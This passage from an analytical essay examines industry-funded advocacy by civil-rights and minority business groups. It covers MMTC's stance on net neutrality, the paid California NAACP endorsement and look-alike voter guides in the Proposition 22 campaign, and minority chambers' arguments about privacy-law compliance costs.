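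By 2014 MMTC was making the same claim against Title II, while supporting open-internet rules under Section 706. But the *Verizon* judges had accepted that net neutrality could serve Section 706's purpose of speeding up the building of networks, because open networks attract new services, which raise demand for broadband. MMTC was therefore relying on a ruling that contradicted its 2010 warning. Its position was consistent only if other powers in Title II, above all price regulation, deterred investors, rather than net neutrality itself.

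The FCC had tried to remove that fear by promising not to regulate prices and by setting aside more than 700 rules that would normally apply to common carriers. MMTC replied that a later commission could reverse those decisions, and that the FCC had set some rules aside only "for now." Investors might reasonably worry about that, but it would take evidence to show that they did.

USTelecom, the trade association that led the lawsuit against the rules, reported that broadband investment fell in both 2015 and 2016. MMTC cited those figures to the FCC as evidence for repeal. The economist Hal Singer's *2016 Broadband Capex Survey* (2017) found that the largest providers invested 5.6 percent less in 2016 than in 2014. Free Press, which campaigned for the rules, reported in *It's Working* (2017) that publicly traded providers invested 5 percent more in the two years after the FCC's vote than in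 the two years before.

The two comparisons reached opposite results largely because they counted different things. Singer left out phones that Sprint leased to its customers and AT&T's spending in Mexico and on satellite television, since none of that built American broadband, so his measure is more relevant. But neither comparison shows what companies would have spent without the rules. AT&T, for example, had finished its large LTE expansion in 2014 and would probably have spent less on its wireless network afterward anyway.

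The repeal took effect in June 2018. According to USTelecom, investment had begun to recover in 2017, while Title II was still in force, although companies already knew that Pai intended to remove it. Investment rose to about $80 billion in 2018 and fell to about $78 billion in 2019, the first full year without the rules. If Title II had been holding back a lot of construction, the repeal should have produced a larger and more lasting rise.

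In *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2020), Christopher Hooton found no effect on US telecom investment from the rule changes of 2010, 2015 and 2017. He had been chief economist of the Internet Association, whose members, including Google and Facebook, favored the rules. In *Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (2023), Briglauer, Cambini, Gugler and colleagues compared wealthy countries over about two decades and found that net neutrality rules were associated with substantially less fiber investment. Their result is the best support for MMTC's claim, but it draws on many national markets and kinds of rules. It is therefore weaker evidence about Title II than the American research, which is consistent with a small effect or none.

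### Whether investment would have reached the unconnected

National spending totals do not show where companies build, and much of the spending goes to faster service for people who already have it. MMTC itself made this point in December 2017, when Honig and Winston wrote that redlining by broadband companies "has happened, is happening, and will happen," and quoted Pai's description of companies deciding that poor neighborhoods were not worth the money. A company that avoids a neighborhood because its residents are poor may keep avoiding it when regulation eases.

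A legal duty to build in poor and minority areas would address the problem more directly, but the telephone companies had opposed one. In 2006 Julia Johnson, who later chaired MMTC's board, testified against a bill that would have required them to extend service to those areas. Under questioning from Representative Ed Markey, she admitted that telephone companies were paying her, according to The Intercept.

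A lack of construction was also not the main reason that many people had no broadband. In its 2017 filing, MMTC cited its own research, in which many offline Black and Hispanic Americans gave lack of relevance as their first reason and lack of digital skills as their second. Cost was another large obstacle. MMTC said the FCC's key challenge was to improve digital literacy, increase relevance and reduce costs, and new cables do little about the first two.

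The federal Lifeline program subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households. In his first weeks as chairman, Pai stopped nine companies from offering discounted broadband through it. MMTC's president, Kim Keenan, nevertheless praised him as "really focused on closing the digital divide." MMTC did ask him to preserve the program, and argued that it could legally cover broadband even without Title II. The Voices for Internet Freedom Coalition warned that Title II was critical to subsidies for broadband sold on its own. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not adequately addressed that problem when it repealed the rules. MMTC had supported a legal change that put the most direct help for its constituents at risk.

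### Free data

MMTC had a stronger argument about zero rating, the practice of letting customers use certain services without counting them against a monthly data limit. T-Mobile's Binge On, for example, exempted video from many services. In Pew Research Center surveys that MMTC cited, 12 percent of African Americans and 13 percent of Latinos depended on a smartphone to get online, compared with 4 percent of white Americans. Black and Latino smartphone owners were also more likely to reach their data limits, receive unexpectedly high bills and cancel service, so free data saved them money.

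Opponents of zero rating, which exempts some services from data charges, objected that it lets a carrier steer customers toward the services it chooses. A small business's service looks expensive to use if it isn't exempt and a competitor's is. MMTC argued that free data could help small minority-owned businesses reach customers, but those businesses are the least able to pay if carriers charge for the exemption.

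The 2015 rules did not prohibit these plans. The FCC said it would judge them case by case under a general standard of conduct. Later events lend some support to MMTC's complaint that nobody could predict the result. In November 2015 Wheeler called Binge On "highly innovative and highly competitive." A month later his staff sent letters asking T-Mobile and AT&T about their free-data plans. In January 2017 the staff concluded that some carriers' plans violated the standard, and in February, under Pai, they withdrew the finding.

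MMTC exaggerated, though, when it told the FCC that the agency was "closing the door" on free data. The plans stayed on sale throughout the dispute, and in July 2017, with the rules still in force, MMTC observed that free data had led to unlimited plans. The risk of discouraging useful offers was a reason to write a clearer standard for zero rating, but it had little to do with blocking or throttling.

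### The rules in court

In June 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 rules by two votes to one, rejecting the challenge that MMTC had supported. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. In October 2019 the same court let most of the repeal stand but ordered the agency to reconsider its effects on Lifeline, public safety and access to utility poles.

In April 2024 the FCC, with a new Democratic majority, voted 3 to 2 to restore Title II and the net neutrality rules. Industry associations sued again. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges need not accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati suspended the rules in August. Because of *Loper Bright*, its judges interpreted the Communications Act for themselves, and on January 2, 2025, they held that broadband is an information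 service and struck down the rules.

The FCC can no longer restore Title II regulation by reversing its own position, as it did in 2015 and 2024. California and some other states have their own net neutrality laws, but a national rule like the 2015 one would need an act of Congress. MMTC's coalition asked for such an act in 2017, and Congress had not passed one by the time of the ruling.

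## Paid endorsements in the Proposition 22 campaign

The telecom companies had wanted allies who could help them with regulators, judges and Congress, but in 2020 five app companies (Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates) needed the votes of Californians. They had written Proposition 22, a ballot measure that would let them keep treating their drivers and couriers as independent contractors, and they presented it partly as a racial justice measure. Their most prominent civil-rights supporter, Alice Huffman, was president of the California NAACP and also ran a consulting firm that the campaign was paying.

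### From AB 5 to the ballot

California employers must pay their employees a minimum wage, overtime and paid sick leave, and contribute to unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. Independent contractors get none of this. In 2018, the state's Supreme Court made contractor status much harder to claim in *Dynamex*. A company had to prove that a worker was free from its control, did work outside its usual business, and had an independent trade in the same kind of work. The legislature extended this test to the whole labor code in a 2019 law, AB 5. Ride-hailing companies would have trouble showing that their drivers work outside the companies' usual business.

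Uber and Lyft said that AB 5 did not apply to them. The state's attorney general and several city attorneys sued them in May 2020. In August a judge ordered the companies to comply, and an appeals court upheld the order on October 22, twelve days before the election. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had already set aside $30 million each for a ballot campaign in August 2019, before the legislature passed AB 5, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*.

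Proposition 22 classified app-based drivers as contractors and gave them a few benefits. Companies had to guarantee 120 percent of the minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile, but only for "engaged time", which runs from accepting a request to completing it. Drivers who averaged at least 15 engaged hours a week got money toward health insurance, and companies had to provide on-the-job accident insurance. The measure also restricted local rules for the industry, and the legislature could amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house.

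The companies spent about $205 million, more than any California initiative campaign had raised before. The opponents, mostly labor unions, raised about $19 million. Voters approved the measure on November 3, 2020, with 58.6 percent of the vote.

### Alice Huffman's two jobs

Huffman opened her firm, AC Public Affairs, in 1988 and became president of the California NAACP in 1999. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in September 2020 that she ran the firm with her sister and that it helped campaigns build coalitions and spread their messages, partly through a newsletter called "Minority News". The Proposition 22 campaign began paying the firm in February, in installments of $10,000 and $15,000, and had paid it $95,000 by October 9, according to CNET's *Uber, Lyft paid nearly $100K to firm of NAACP leader* (2020). That was less than 0.05 percent of what the companies spent on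 the campaign.

Other campaigns paid the leader of the California NAACP far more that year, according to the payments listed in the Los Angeles Times' *California NAACP leader to step down amid conflict-of-interest criticism* (2020).

| Measure | Huffman's position | Paid to her firm in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 15, higher taxes on business property to fund schools and local services | Against | $740,000 |
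| Proposition 21, wider rent control | Against | $620,000 |
| Proposition 25, an end to cash bail | Against | $200,000 |
| Proposition 22, contractor status for app-based drivers | For | $95,000 |
| Proposition 23, new rules for dialysis clinics | Against | $85,000 |

All five votes went the way she wanted. She earned more than $4 million from ballot campaigns over two decades, according to the nonprofit news site CalMatters (2020).

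Huffman argued for Proposition 22 in an opinion article in the Observer, a Black newspaper in Southern California. She pointed out that the legislature had exempted more than 100 occupations from AB 5, including lawyers, architects and travel agents. Most people in those jobs were white, while most app-based drivers were not. She called the measure "a win-win" that would save hundreds of thousands of jobs for "Black and Brown workers". Uber used that sentence in an email titled "Why communities of color support Prop 22", and a Facebook advertisement quoted her line that politicians were "stubbornly advancing disastrous laws and lawsuits". The copy of the article on the campaign's website identifies her only as president of the NAACP conference.

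In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 22* also lists Huffman's organization, the "California State NAACP", among the supporters. The presidents of its Los Angeles and Hayward branches signed the campaign's arguments. Huffman did not, although Sammon (2020) wrote in *How Uber and Lyft Are Buying Labor Laws* that she promoted the measure in the guide. She did sign arguments there against several other measures, using her NAACP title and not mentioning her firm's contracts. Voters could find the payments only in campaign finance records.

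None of this appears to have broken the law. A spokesman for the state's campaign finance regulator told CNET that people and organizations are free to endorse ballot measures, though he would not discuss Huffman's case. Jessica Levinson, a professor at Loyola Law School, told KQED that campaigns may pay for endorsements but that voters should know about the payments.

Huffman told the Los Angeles Times that she worked only for campaigns that the state NAACP had endorsed, and that an endorsement required a majority vote of its board. "I took positions I thought were right for the community," she said. If she kept to that rule, every campaign she worked for would have had the NAACP's endorsement, whether or not money had influenced anyone. The rule would also have given her a financial interest in the board's decisions. Outsiders could not check how the board voted, and Darrell Goode, president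 of the Santa Monica-Venice branch, asked for the minutes and could not get them.

The other campaigns offer some evidence that money mattered. The campaign against Proposition 15 made its first payment to her firm, $70,000, six days before the state NAACP published its report criticizing the measure. She also took money from the bail industry to defend cash bail, which the national NAACP had urged states to reject. But some progressives shared her objection that the computerized risk assessments judges would have used instead of bail discriminate against minorities.

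Some local leaders campaigned against their own state organization. Goode told voters to ignore its endorsements, and said afterward that the conflict had "cost us a lot". Jethroe Moore, who led the San Jose branch, wrote an article supporting Proposition 15, and the state conference reprimanded him. Goode also asked the national NAACP to investigate Huffman, who sat on its board.

On November 12 Huffman, then 84, resigned as state president for health reasons. She said the criticism had nothing to do with it. She kept her seat on the national board, and the NAACP (2020) praised her two decades of service in a November 23 statement. Two months later the national organization signed a letter telling Congress that app-based workers are employees and deserve the same protections as others.

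### Chambers, clergy and the National Action Network

Besides Huffman, the campaign, Protect App-Based Drivers & Services, had the support of many other groups. It published a joint letter to elected officials from the state NAACP, the National Action Network, the Sí Se Puede Foundation, the California Black Chamber of Commerce and others. The groups wrote that app work suited people who have trouble finding conventional jobs, including people with criminal records. The National Black Chamber of Commerce added that many minority communities had come to rely on the rides and deliveries, the Sacramento Bee's Sheeler reported. Capital & Main's *Racial Justice Activists Split Over Proposition 22* also named ten NAACP chapters and a conference of Baptist ministers in Southern California as allies.

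Some of these allies had reasons that did not depend on payment. Jay King, president of the California Black Chamber of Commerce, asked why anyone would limit opportunities for people who needed as many as they could get. He told Capital & Main that government violence, rather than companies' resistance to unions, caused the country's racial injustice. Many Black business owners would probably have said the same without the campaign.

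The National Action Network had closer ties to the companies. Uber and Lyft had both given it money, according to Sammon. Lyft was working with it on discounted rides, and Uber sponsored a march that the network's founder, Al Sharpton, led in Washington that August. Tecoy Porter, who chaired the network's California organization, said opponents of the measure were willing to sacrifice the jobs of drivers of color. But its western regional director, Jonathan Mosely, thought the measure did not benefit Black workers, according to *The New Racial Wage Code* (Dubal 2022). The president of Black Lives Matter in Sacramento said the campaign had listed her group as a supporter without permission.

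Other civil-rights groups opposed Proposition 22. Rashad Robinson of Color of Change, who had criticized groups for supporting AT&T's merger in 2011, urged a no vote in *Prop 22 is Bad for Black Workers* (2020). Black Women for Wellness Action Project signed the argument against it in the voter guide.

### Advertisements and look-alike voter guides

The campaign coincided with the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Uber put up billboards in several cities reading "If you tolerate racism, delete Uber", and gave $1 million to two groups working on criminal justice. Lyft ran a commercial in which Maya Angelou read one of her poems. Dubal, a law professor who studied ride-hail drivers, notes that Lyft's and Uber's early marketing had shown young white people driving for fun. The Proposition 22 advertisements featured immigrants and single mothers of color who needed the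 income. In September, drivers protested under Uber's Oakland billboard with a matching banner, asking supporters of racial justice to vote no.

The campaign's official name described a coalition of drivers, app companies, small businesses, and public-safety and community groups (California Secretary of State, 2020), but almost all of its money came from five app companies.

Some voters in Southern California also received mailers that looked like voter guides from progressive groups, but the groups did not exist. The mailers were titled "Feel the Bern, Progressive Voter Guide", "Our Voice, Latino Voter Guide" and "Council of Concerned Women Voters Guide". The Hill's *Democrats accuse tech companies of deceitful tactics* (2020) found that on August 28 the campaign reported spending $20,000 on a "progressive slate", $48,750 on a "California Latino voter guide" and $60,000 on a "California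 voter guide". Senator Bernie Sanders, whose slogan appeared on the progressive guide, called it a lie and said he opposed the measure.

The guides were slate mailers, an established form of political advertising in which a vendor sells space to several campaigns in the same mailing. A spokesman told Axios, in *Gig companies face criticism over California campaign tactics*, that about half a dozen campaigns had paid to appear and that Yes on 22 had reported its expenses. That answers the charge of hidden spending, but not the complaint that the guides invented their sponsors. The California NAACP, by contrast, was a real organization with members, and voters who recognized its name had better reason to trust it.

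Uber also asked drivers for videos supporting Proposition 22, and some drivers saw pop-up messages that disappeared only after they indicated support, according to The Markup's *Gig-Worker-Based Tech Companies Are Throwing Everything at a California Election* (2020). Drivers sued, alleging coercion, but a judge refused to issue a temporary order against Uber because he saw no evidence that it had retaliated against anyone.

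Welch (2023) calls the approach "landscaping" in the master's thesis *A Landscaped Campaign*. The drivers were real, unlike the invented supporters of an astroturf campaign, and many needed flexible hours. But the companies chose which of their stories voters saw and left out drivers who also wanted a minimum wage. The description also fits the paid use of Huffman's NAACP title fairly well.

### Flexible work or a lower wage floor

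Supporters argued that AB 5 would force drivers into set shifts and eliminate up to 900,000 jobs. AB 5 only determined who counted as an employee and did not require shifts. But a company that must pay for waiting time has a reason to control when people work. In *Proposition 22* (2020), the state's neutral analysis for voters, the California Legislative Analyst's Office expected that drivers would have less choice over their hours as employees.

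The 900,000 figure came from Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, and amounted to 80 to 90 percent of all drivers. It was a headcount that included many occasional drivers. Dubal cites research showing that drivers who worked more than 30 hours a week did most of the work, so a company could serve many of the same customers with fewer, busier drivers. Large numbers of people would still have lost some extra income during a recession, which was a reasonable concern for a civil-rights group.

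Supporters also cited a finding that drivers preferred contractor status by four to one. The finding came from an informal poll on a drivers' blog that could not confirm respondents were drivers, according to KQED's *Prop. 22 Explained*. Other surveys asked whether the "freedom" of being a contractor outweighed the benefits of a job. Juliet Schor, a sociologist who had interviewed hundreds of gig workers, thought most wanted both flexibility and enough money to pay their bills.

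Dubal objects that Proposition 22 set a lower wage floor for a workforce that was mostly people of color, and regards it as a modern version of a 1930s lobbying effort. Industry representatives at that time sought lower minimum wages in jobs that Black workers held, and warned that equal pay would put them out of work. Some Black leaders accepted lower wages in exchange for jobs, while the NAACP and the National Urban League opposed the lower rates. Dubal briefed newspaper editorial boards at the request of the No campaign, so her neutrality is open to question, but the comparison does not depend on it. She feared that an exemption from regulation would neglect Black communities, and also compares the measure with the New Deal laws that left out farm and domestic workers. David Honig of MMTC had cited those laws in 2010 against net neutrality rules, which he feared would neglect Black communities.

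Lyft said that 69 percent of its US drivers belonged to racial minorities, and a study of the San Francisco area found that 78 percent of drivers there were people of color. Opponents doubted that Proposition 22's new rules against harassment would help these drivers. In the National Employment Law Project's *Rigging the Gig* (2020), Lyft driver Cherri Murphy described a customer who called her "ghetto" and then complained, which led to her suspension from the app.

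### What drivers would earn

Voters heard that drivers would make anything from $5.64 to $27 an hour. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, produced the lowest figure. They started from the guarantee, 120 percent of the $13 state minimum wage, and assumed that drivers spent a third of their time waiting without pay:

13 × 1.2 = 15.60

15.60 × 0.67 ≈ 10.45

Drivers also pay for fuel and wear on their cars, and 30 cents a mile does not cover that cost. After deducting the shortfall, Jacobs and Reich had $5.55 left, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They added $1.22 for the health subsidy and made a further deduction of $1.13:

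5.55 + 1.22 − 1.13 = 5.64

The campaign, Protect App-Based Drivers & Services, replied that the guarantee was "a floor, not a ceiling". It cited a Lyft-funded study by Christopher Thornberg and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, that put earnings at $25 to $27 an hour. In *Prop 22 would lead to hourly earnings well above California's minimum wage*, it faulted the Berkeley economists for ignoring data showing that drivers already earned more than the guarantee. Jacobs and Reich replied in *The Effects of Proposition 22 on Driver Earnings* that Thornberg's evidence did not apply to California and that he had overlooked another Lyft-funded study that found lower pay there. The campaign responded by calling the Berkeley center union-led and noting that Reich had spoken at an opponents' rally.

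| Source | Dollars per hour | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on 22 campaign | About 21 | Guaranteed pay, for engaged time only |
| Jacobs and Reich | 5.64 | Guaranteed pay, spread over all working time, after costs |
| Thornberg and colleagues | 25 to 27 | Expected earnings under the measure |
| Legislative Analyst's Office | 11 to 16 | What most drivers already earned, after waiting time and costs |

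The Legislative Analyst's range is the best guide to actual pay, and it extends above and below the $13 minimum wage. The $5.64 figure shows how little the law would protect a driver when business was slow, as it was for much of 2020, rather than what a typical driver would take home. Dubal calculated that a San Francisco driver who worked 50 hours a week would be entitled to at least $634 less under Proposition 22 than as an employee, counting lost mileage payments. The opponents were right about the legal minimum, but whether drivers as a group would have been better off as employees also depended on how many would have kept their work.

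Many voters seem to have misunderstood the measure. In an early-voting survey that Welch cites, 40 percent of yes voters said they had supported it to secure a living wage for drivers. The official summary, whose reading level corresponds to 18 years of schooling, mentioned "minimum earnings" but not that they applied only to engaged time.

Few polls on the measure reported results by race. Dubal, using unpublished data, reports that 44 percent of Black voters supported it and 35 percent opposed it, while Latino and Asian American voters were more evenly split and less favorable than white voters. The remaining 21 percent of Black voters were probably undecided or skipped the question. A University of California, Berkeley, poll in mid-October found that 46 percent of all likely voters supported the measure and 42 percent opposed it. Black voters may therefore have been less opposed than the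 electorate as a whole, but these figures cannot establish whether Huffman's endorsement contributed.

### The same method in other states

The companies also used the method in other states. The best-documented case was in Illinois, where a state legislator was preparing a bill that could make gig workers employees. The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Donated to Community Groups* (2021) found that Lyft had put $1.2 million into a political committee, Illinoisans for Independent Work. On October 23, 2020, the committee gave 33 nonprofits and business associations between $2,500 and $5,000 each. In January 2021, Lyft and four of those groups, including the Illinois State Black Chamber of Commerce and the Illinois Hispanic Chamber of Commerce, were among the founders of a new Illinois Coalition for Independent Work. An opinion article supporting the cause ran in a Black newspaper, then word for word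 in a bilingual newspaper a week later, and a version followed in Crain's Chicago Business.

The four groups began their advocacy soon after they received the money, which is consistent with payment having motivated it. But 29 of the 33 recipients were not founding members, so a small grant did not reliably produce a public ally. The grants totaled at most $165,000, while the committee paid consulting firms almost $1 million.

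In New York, a similar coalition listed 46 members, including the National Action Network and Arc of Justice, a community group that named Uber as a benefactor. Four Buffalo organizations on the list had never agreed to join, and the coalition removed them after they complained. Its spokeswoman said an outside consultant had brought them in. The list also included the NAACP, although the national organization had just told Congress that app workers were employees. The entry may have reflected a local branch's view or been another mistake. A deal on a New York gig-work bill collapsed in June 2021.

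In New Jersey, the payment came after the endorsement instead of before it. The head of the Urban League of Essex County wrote in March 2021 that app work empowered women of color, and a month later DoorDash paid $5,000 to sponsor the group's gala. DoorDash described the gift as part of a long-term partnership with the National Urban League. The Teamsters union, which had helped fund the No campaign in California, asked shareholders to require both companies to disclose more about their lobbying, but only 30 percent of Uber's shareholders voted in favor.

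The companies also proposed a Massachusetts ballot measure modeled on Proposition 22. Jacobs and Reich (2021) estimated in *Massachusetts Uber/Lyft Ballot Proposition Would Create Subminimum Wage* that it would guarantee as little as $4.82 an hour. The state's highest court kept it off the 2022 ballot.

### The courts and the 2025 bargaining law

In January 2021 the Service Employees International Union and four drivers sued to overturn Proposition 22. A county judge ruled in August that it was unenforceable, partly because it limited the legislature's power over workers' compensation. An appeals court reversed his ruling in March 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024, so the drivers remained contractors.

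The appeals court struck out one clause, which had required a seven-eighths vote for any law on drivers' collective bargaining. The legislature could then pass such a law by ordinary means, and in 2025 California gave Uber and Lyft drivers the right to bargain collectively, KQED reported. Proposition 22 still governs their pay and benefits, although KQED has reported that drivers have seen little of what it promised and that the state has done little to enforce it.

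## Minority business groups and privacy, antitrust and platform liability law

In California, Uber and Lyft had argued that a labor law would take work away from drivers of color. Google, Amazon and Facebook faced laws on privacy, competition and liability for what their users post. Their allies argued that the cost of complying with rules aimed at large companies would hurt small and minority-owned businesses most. Minority chambers of commerce could make this argument on behalf of their members. On liability, where few shop owners had much at stake, Google trained individual advocates of color.

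### Broadband privacy in 2016

The first big privacy fight concerned the telephone and cable companies, whose allies complained that Google and Facebook faced lighter rules. When the FCC reclassified broadband as a common-carrier service in 2015, the FTC lost its authority over internet providers' privacy practices, because it cannot regulate common carriers. In 2016 the FCC proposed its own rules, under which providers would need a customer's advance permission (opt-in consent) to use or share personal data for most purposes beyond selling communications services.

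MMTC, whose events Comcast, AT&T and Verizon sponsored, objected in May. Eight groups joined its *Comments of the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council* (2016): Blacks in Government, Consumer Policy Solutions, the Latino coalition HTTP, the LGBT Technology Partnership, the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, the National Puerto Rican Chamber of Commerce, an association of Black state legislators and an association of Black county officials. At least two of the eight had also had links to the industry, HTTP through one of Verizon's lobbying firms and the National Coalition through an AT&T executive on its board.

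The nine groups argued that consumers do not distinguish between their internet provider and the websites they visit, so separate rules for providers would confuse them. They preferred the FTC's approach, which depends on how sensitive the data is rather than on who collects it. They also defended discounts for customers who agree to share their data, comparing these to supermarket loyalty cards. Cost keeps many poor households offline, and a provider that earns money from advertising could charge them less. In a reply that July, MMTC (2016) and its partners added that providers making such offers should explain in plain English what data they want and what the service costs customers who don't share it.

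Color of Change and other racial-justice groups asked the FCC to ban these discounts. According to Free Press' *Racial-Justice Groups Call for Strong Broadband-Privacy Rules* (2016), keeping one's data private could cost as much as $800 a year, and poorer families would have to give up their privacy to pay for necessities. Both sides were describing the same price difference. Whether it is a discount or a penalty depends on what a provider would charge everyone if it could not profit from customers' data, which neither side could know.

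The groups also disagreed about whether internet providers should face stricter rules than websites. Free Press pointed out that a provider can follow a customer from site to site, and that Cox and a Comcast subsidiary already used data on ethnicity and income to target advertisements. MMTC cited research by the privacy scholar Peter Swire, which found that phone operating systems often have access to as much user data as a provider does, or more. Swire's finding is a stronger argument for regulating Google and Apple too than for leaving Comcast alone.

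Civil-rights and technology groups had earlier written to the FCC, asking it to examine how providers' use of data might harm historically disadvantaged communities, according to New America's *OTI Joins Coalition Urging FCC to Consider Civil Rights Principles* (2016). MediaPost's *Consumer Groups Fire Back At Broadband Industry* reports that the FCC adopted its rules that October by three votes to two. The FCC limited the opt-in requirement to sensitive data, as MMTC had asked, but counted browsing history as sensitive.

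Congress repealed the rules in the spring of 2017. That January, the ACLU (2017), Color of Change, the National Hispanic Media Coalition and others had warned in a letter that the FTC could not take over, because a federal appeals court had recently put common carriers entirely outside its authority. The FTC, MMTC's preferred regulator, regained its power over broadband only in June 2018, when the repeal of Title II took effect.

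### A single national privacy law

In May 2018 MMTC (2018) and 49 other organizations sent Congress privacy principles. The signatories included the NAACP, the National Urban League, LULAC and five minority chambers of commerce. In much of their letter, they attacked online platforms for tracking users and for letting advertisers exclude people by race. They wanted anti-discrimination law to cover decisions by algorithms and opposed letting companies force users into private arbitration, positions that large technology companies had little reason to push for.

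The letter also said, "Consumers simply cannot rely on rules that vary by state," a principle that companies liked. A federal law that followed it would override any stricter state law, such as the one California passed the next month. In December MMTC told the Commerce Department that a uniform federal framework, enforced by the FTC, should replace the "patchwork" of state laws. MMTC agreed that small businesses holding little personal information should not face undue burdens, but said that concern had to be weighed against protecting vulnerable communities.

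### Minority chambers and California's privacy laws

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect on January 1, 2020, lets residents see the personal data that companies hold about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. In Fox and Hounds Daily's *AG Becerra Must Ensure Proposed Privacy Regulations Don’t Deliver Knock-Out Punch*, the chief executive of a Hispanic chamber of commerce warned that the attorney general's draft regulations could disproportionately harm Latino-owned businesses, many of which are new and vulnerable to extra requirements. The California Asian Pacific Chamber of Commerce and the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce signed *Time to follow through on promises to fix the CCPA*, a letter published by the small-business association NFIB. The letter asked the legislature to amend the law because small and new companies without compliance staff could not get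 guidance on it.

Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer whose campaign had led to the 2018 law, then proposed a ballot initiative to strengthen it. In the spring of 2020, the state's Asian, Black and Hispanic chambers joined insurers and other businesses in NFIB's *Business leaders ask Mactaggart to drop initiative*, which argued that the new mandates would burden employers during the pandemic. California Insider's *Small businesses say new privacy act hurts them at the worst time* cited an estimate that complying would initially cost a business with 20 or fewer employees $50,000. The estimate came from Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consultancy that had assessed the 2018 law for the attorney general.

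Mactaggart went ahead with his initiative, which became Proposition 24. The California Black Chamber of Commerce then changed sides. Its president, Jay King, said the measure would leave small and minority-owned businesses "better able to comply," according to Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Prominent Black community organizations endorse Prop 24*. Yes on Prop 24 also listed Alice Huffman of the California NAACP among its supporters. Voters approved the measure that November, and its main provisions took effect in 2023.

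Business groups took the argument to other states. In March 2019, the Illinois Hispanic Chamber of Commerce, the Iowa Association of Business and Industry (2019) and many others signed a letter asking states to hold off on privacy laws and Congress to preempt them. A similar open letter argued that California's regulations would eliminate jobs without adequately protecting consumers' data, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Organizations around the country, representing thousands of small businesses, send open letter*.

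There is little evidence that online platforms paid for the chambers' part in these letters. The California Hispanic Chamber's known sponsor was AT&T, and the Illinois chamber received its grant from Lyft's committee more than a year after the 2019 letter. Restaurants and insurers made the same complaints, and chambers of commerce routinely object to the cost of regulation. The chambers' existing views are enough to explain the letters, at least until the California Black Chamber's reversal.

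### Which businesses California's law covers

The compliance-cost argument depends on how many small businesses a law covers. The 2018 law applied only to for-profit businesses operating in California that met at least one of three tests:

- annual revenue above $25 million;
- buying, receiving, selling or sharing, for commercial purposes, the personal information of at least 50,000 California consumers, households or devices a year;
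- earning at least half of their revenue from selling personal information.

The revenue test excludes nearly all small businesses. A company with 20 employees would have to take in $1.25 million for each of them to exceed $25 million. The U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce (2022) says that the country's more than five million Hispanic-owned businesses contribute over $800 billion a year to the economy. Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough average:

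800 billion / 5 million = $160,000

The average business would have to grow more than 150-fold to reach the threshold.

The second test was the real problem for small businesses. Websites routinely record information about visitors' phones and computers, and a site reached the limit with surprisingly few of them:

50,000 / 365 ≈ 137 new devices a day

Proposition 24 doubled the threshold to 100,000, stopped counting devices and dropped the word "receiving," so a company that only collects data for its own use no longer meets this test. Four hypothetical businesses illustrate the effect.

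| Business | 2018 law | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant with $900,000 in sales and 5,000 customers a year | Exempt | Exempt |
| Online shop with $900,000 in sales, whose advertising trackers share data on 200 new Californian visitors a day (73,000 a year) | Covered | Exempt |
| Supermarket chain with $40 million in sales | Covered | Covered |
| Three-person company that earns all its money by selling personal data | Covered | Covered |

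A $50,000 bill would have been serious for the online shop, at more than 5 percent of a year's sales, but it would be only 0.2 percent of sales for a company with $25 million in revenue. The chambers therefore had a sound complaint about the second test, and King's reason for endorsing Proposition 24 is consistent with the changes the measure made. Their argument was much weaker for minority-owned businesses in general, because the law never covered most of them.

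A privacy law can still burden small businesses that it exempts. A large company that must comply may require its small suppliers to accept new contract terms about data. Small businesses also buy targeted advertising from Google and Facebook, and a law that limits tracking may make those advertisements less effective. Raising the exemption threshold does not remove this second burden, because it does not come from compliance. It also matters most to the platforms, because they sell the advertisements.

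Research partly supports the chambers. The University of Colorado Boulder's *How privacy rules meant to protect consumers may hurt small businesses* (2025) reports that nearly 20 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by 2025. It also reports that John Lynch, who studies consumer behavior, and his co-authors found that rules modeled on Europe's can raise compliance costs, reduce innovation and worsen inequities among consumers. Lynch wanted governments to write privacy rules that account for how small firms and consumers actually use data, not to leave privacy alone.

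### Full Color Future and European privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It covers organizations of every size, although it relaxes some record-keeping for smaller ones. That year Brian Woolfolk, a former Democratic counsel to the House Judiciary Committee, wrote an essay warning against copying the GDPR. He wrote it for Full Color Future, a think tank he had founded to address technology issues for people of color.

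In Full Color Future's *Don’t let internet privacy disputes harm communities of color*, Woolfolk noted that the GDPR allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue, and that the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune had blocked European readers rather than risk breaking it. He asked how minority-owned businesses without lawyers or compliance budgets would manage if media giants struggled to comply. He argued that data sharing had given these businesses marketing tools that only the wealthiest companies could once afford, and that data-driven platforms had also made Black Lives Matter and other movements possible.

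The newspapers are weaker evidence than they appear, because one company, Tronc, owned both when the GDPR took effect. An American business has to follow the regulation only if it offers goods or services to people in Europe or monitors their behavior there, and most neighborhood businesses do neither. But Woolfolk was right that a privacy law without a size threshold can catch small operators. Fan, a legal scholar, examined 571 GDPR penalty decisions from 20 countries and found that many of the targets were small. She warned that broad penalties can be used to harass small businesses and people with few resources to defend themselves.

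In November 2018 Full Color Future (2018) submitted much of the essay to the Commerce Department and added a criticism of California. Woolfolk wrote that Europe and California had acted without enough deliberation, and that a minor change for a Fortune 500 company could be "an extinction level event for a small operation." He did not mention that California's law applied only to businesses above certain thresholds. He reasonably asked federal agencies to study how proposed rules would affect minority businesses and consumers. He also supported data portability, a user's right to move data from one service to another.

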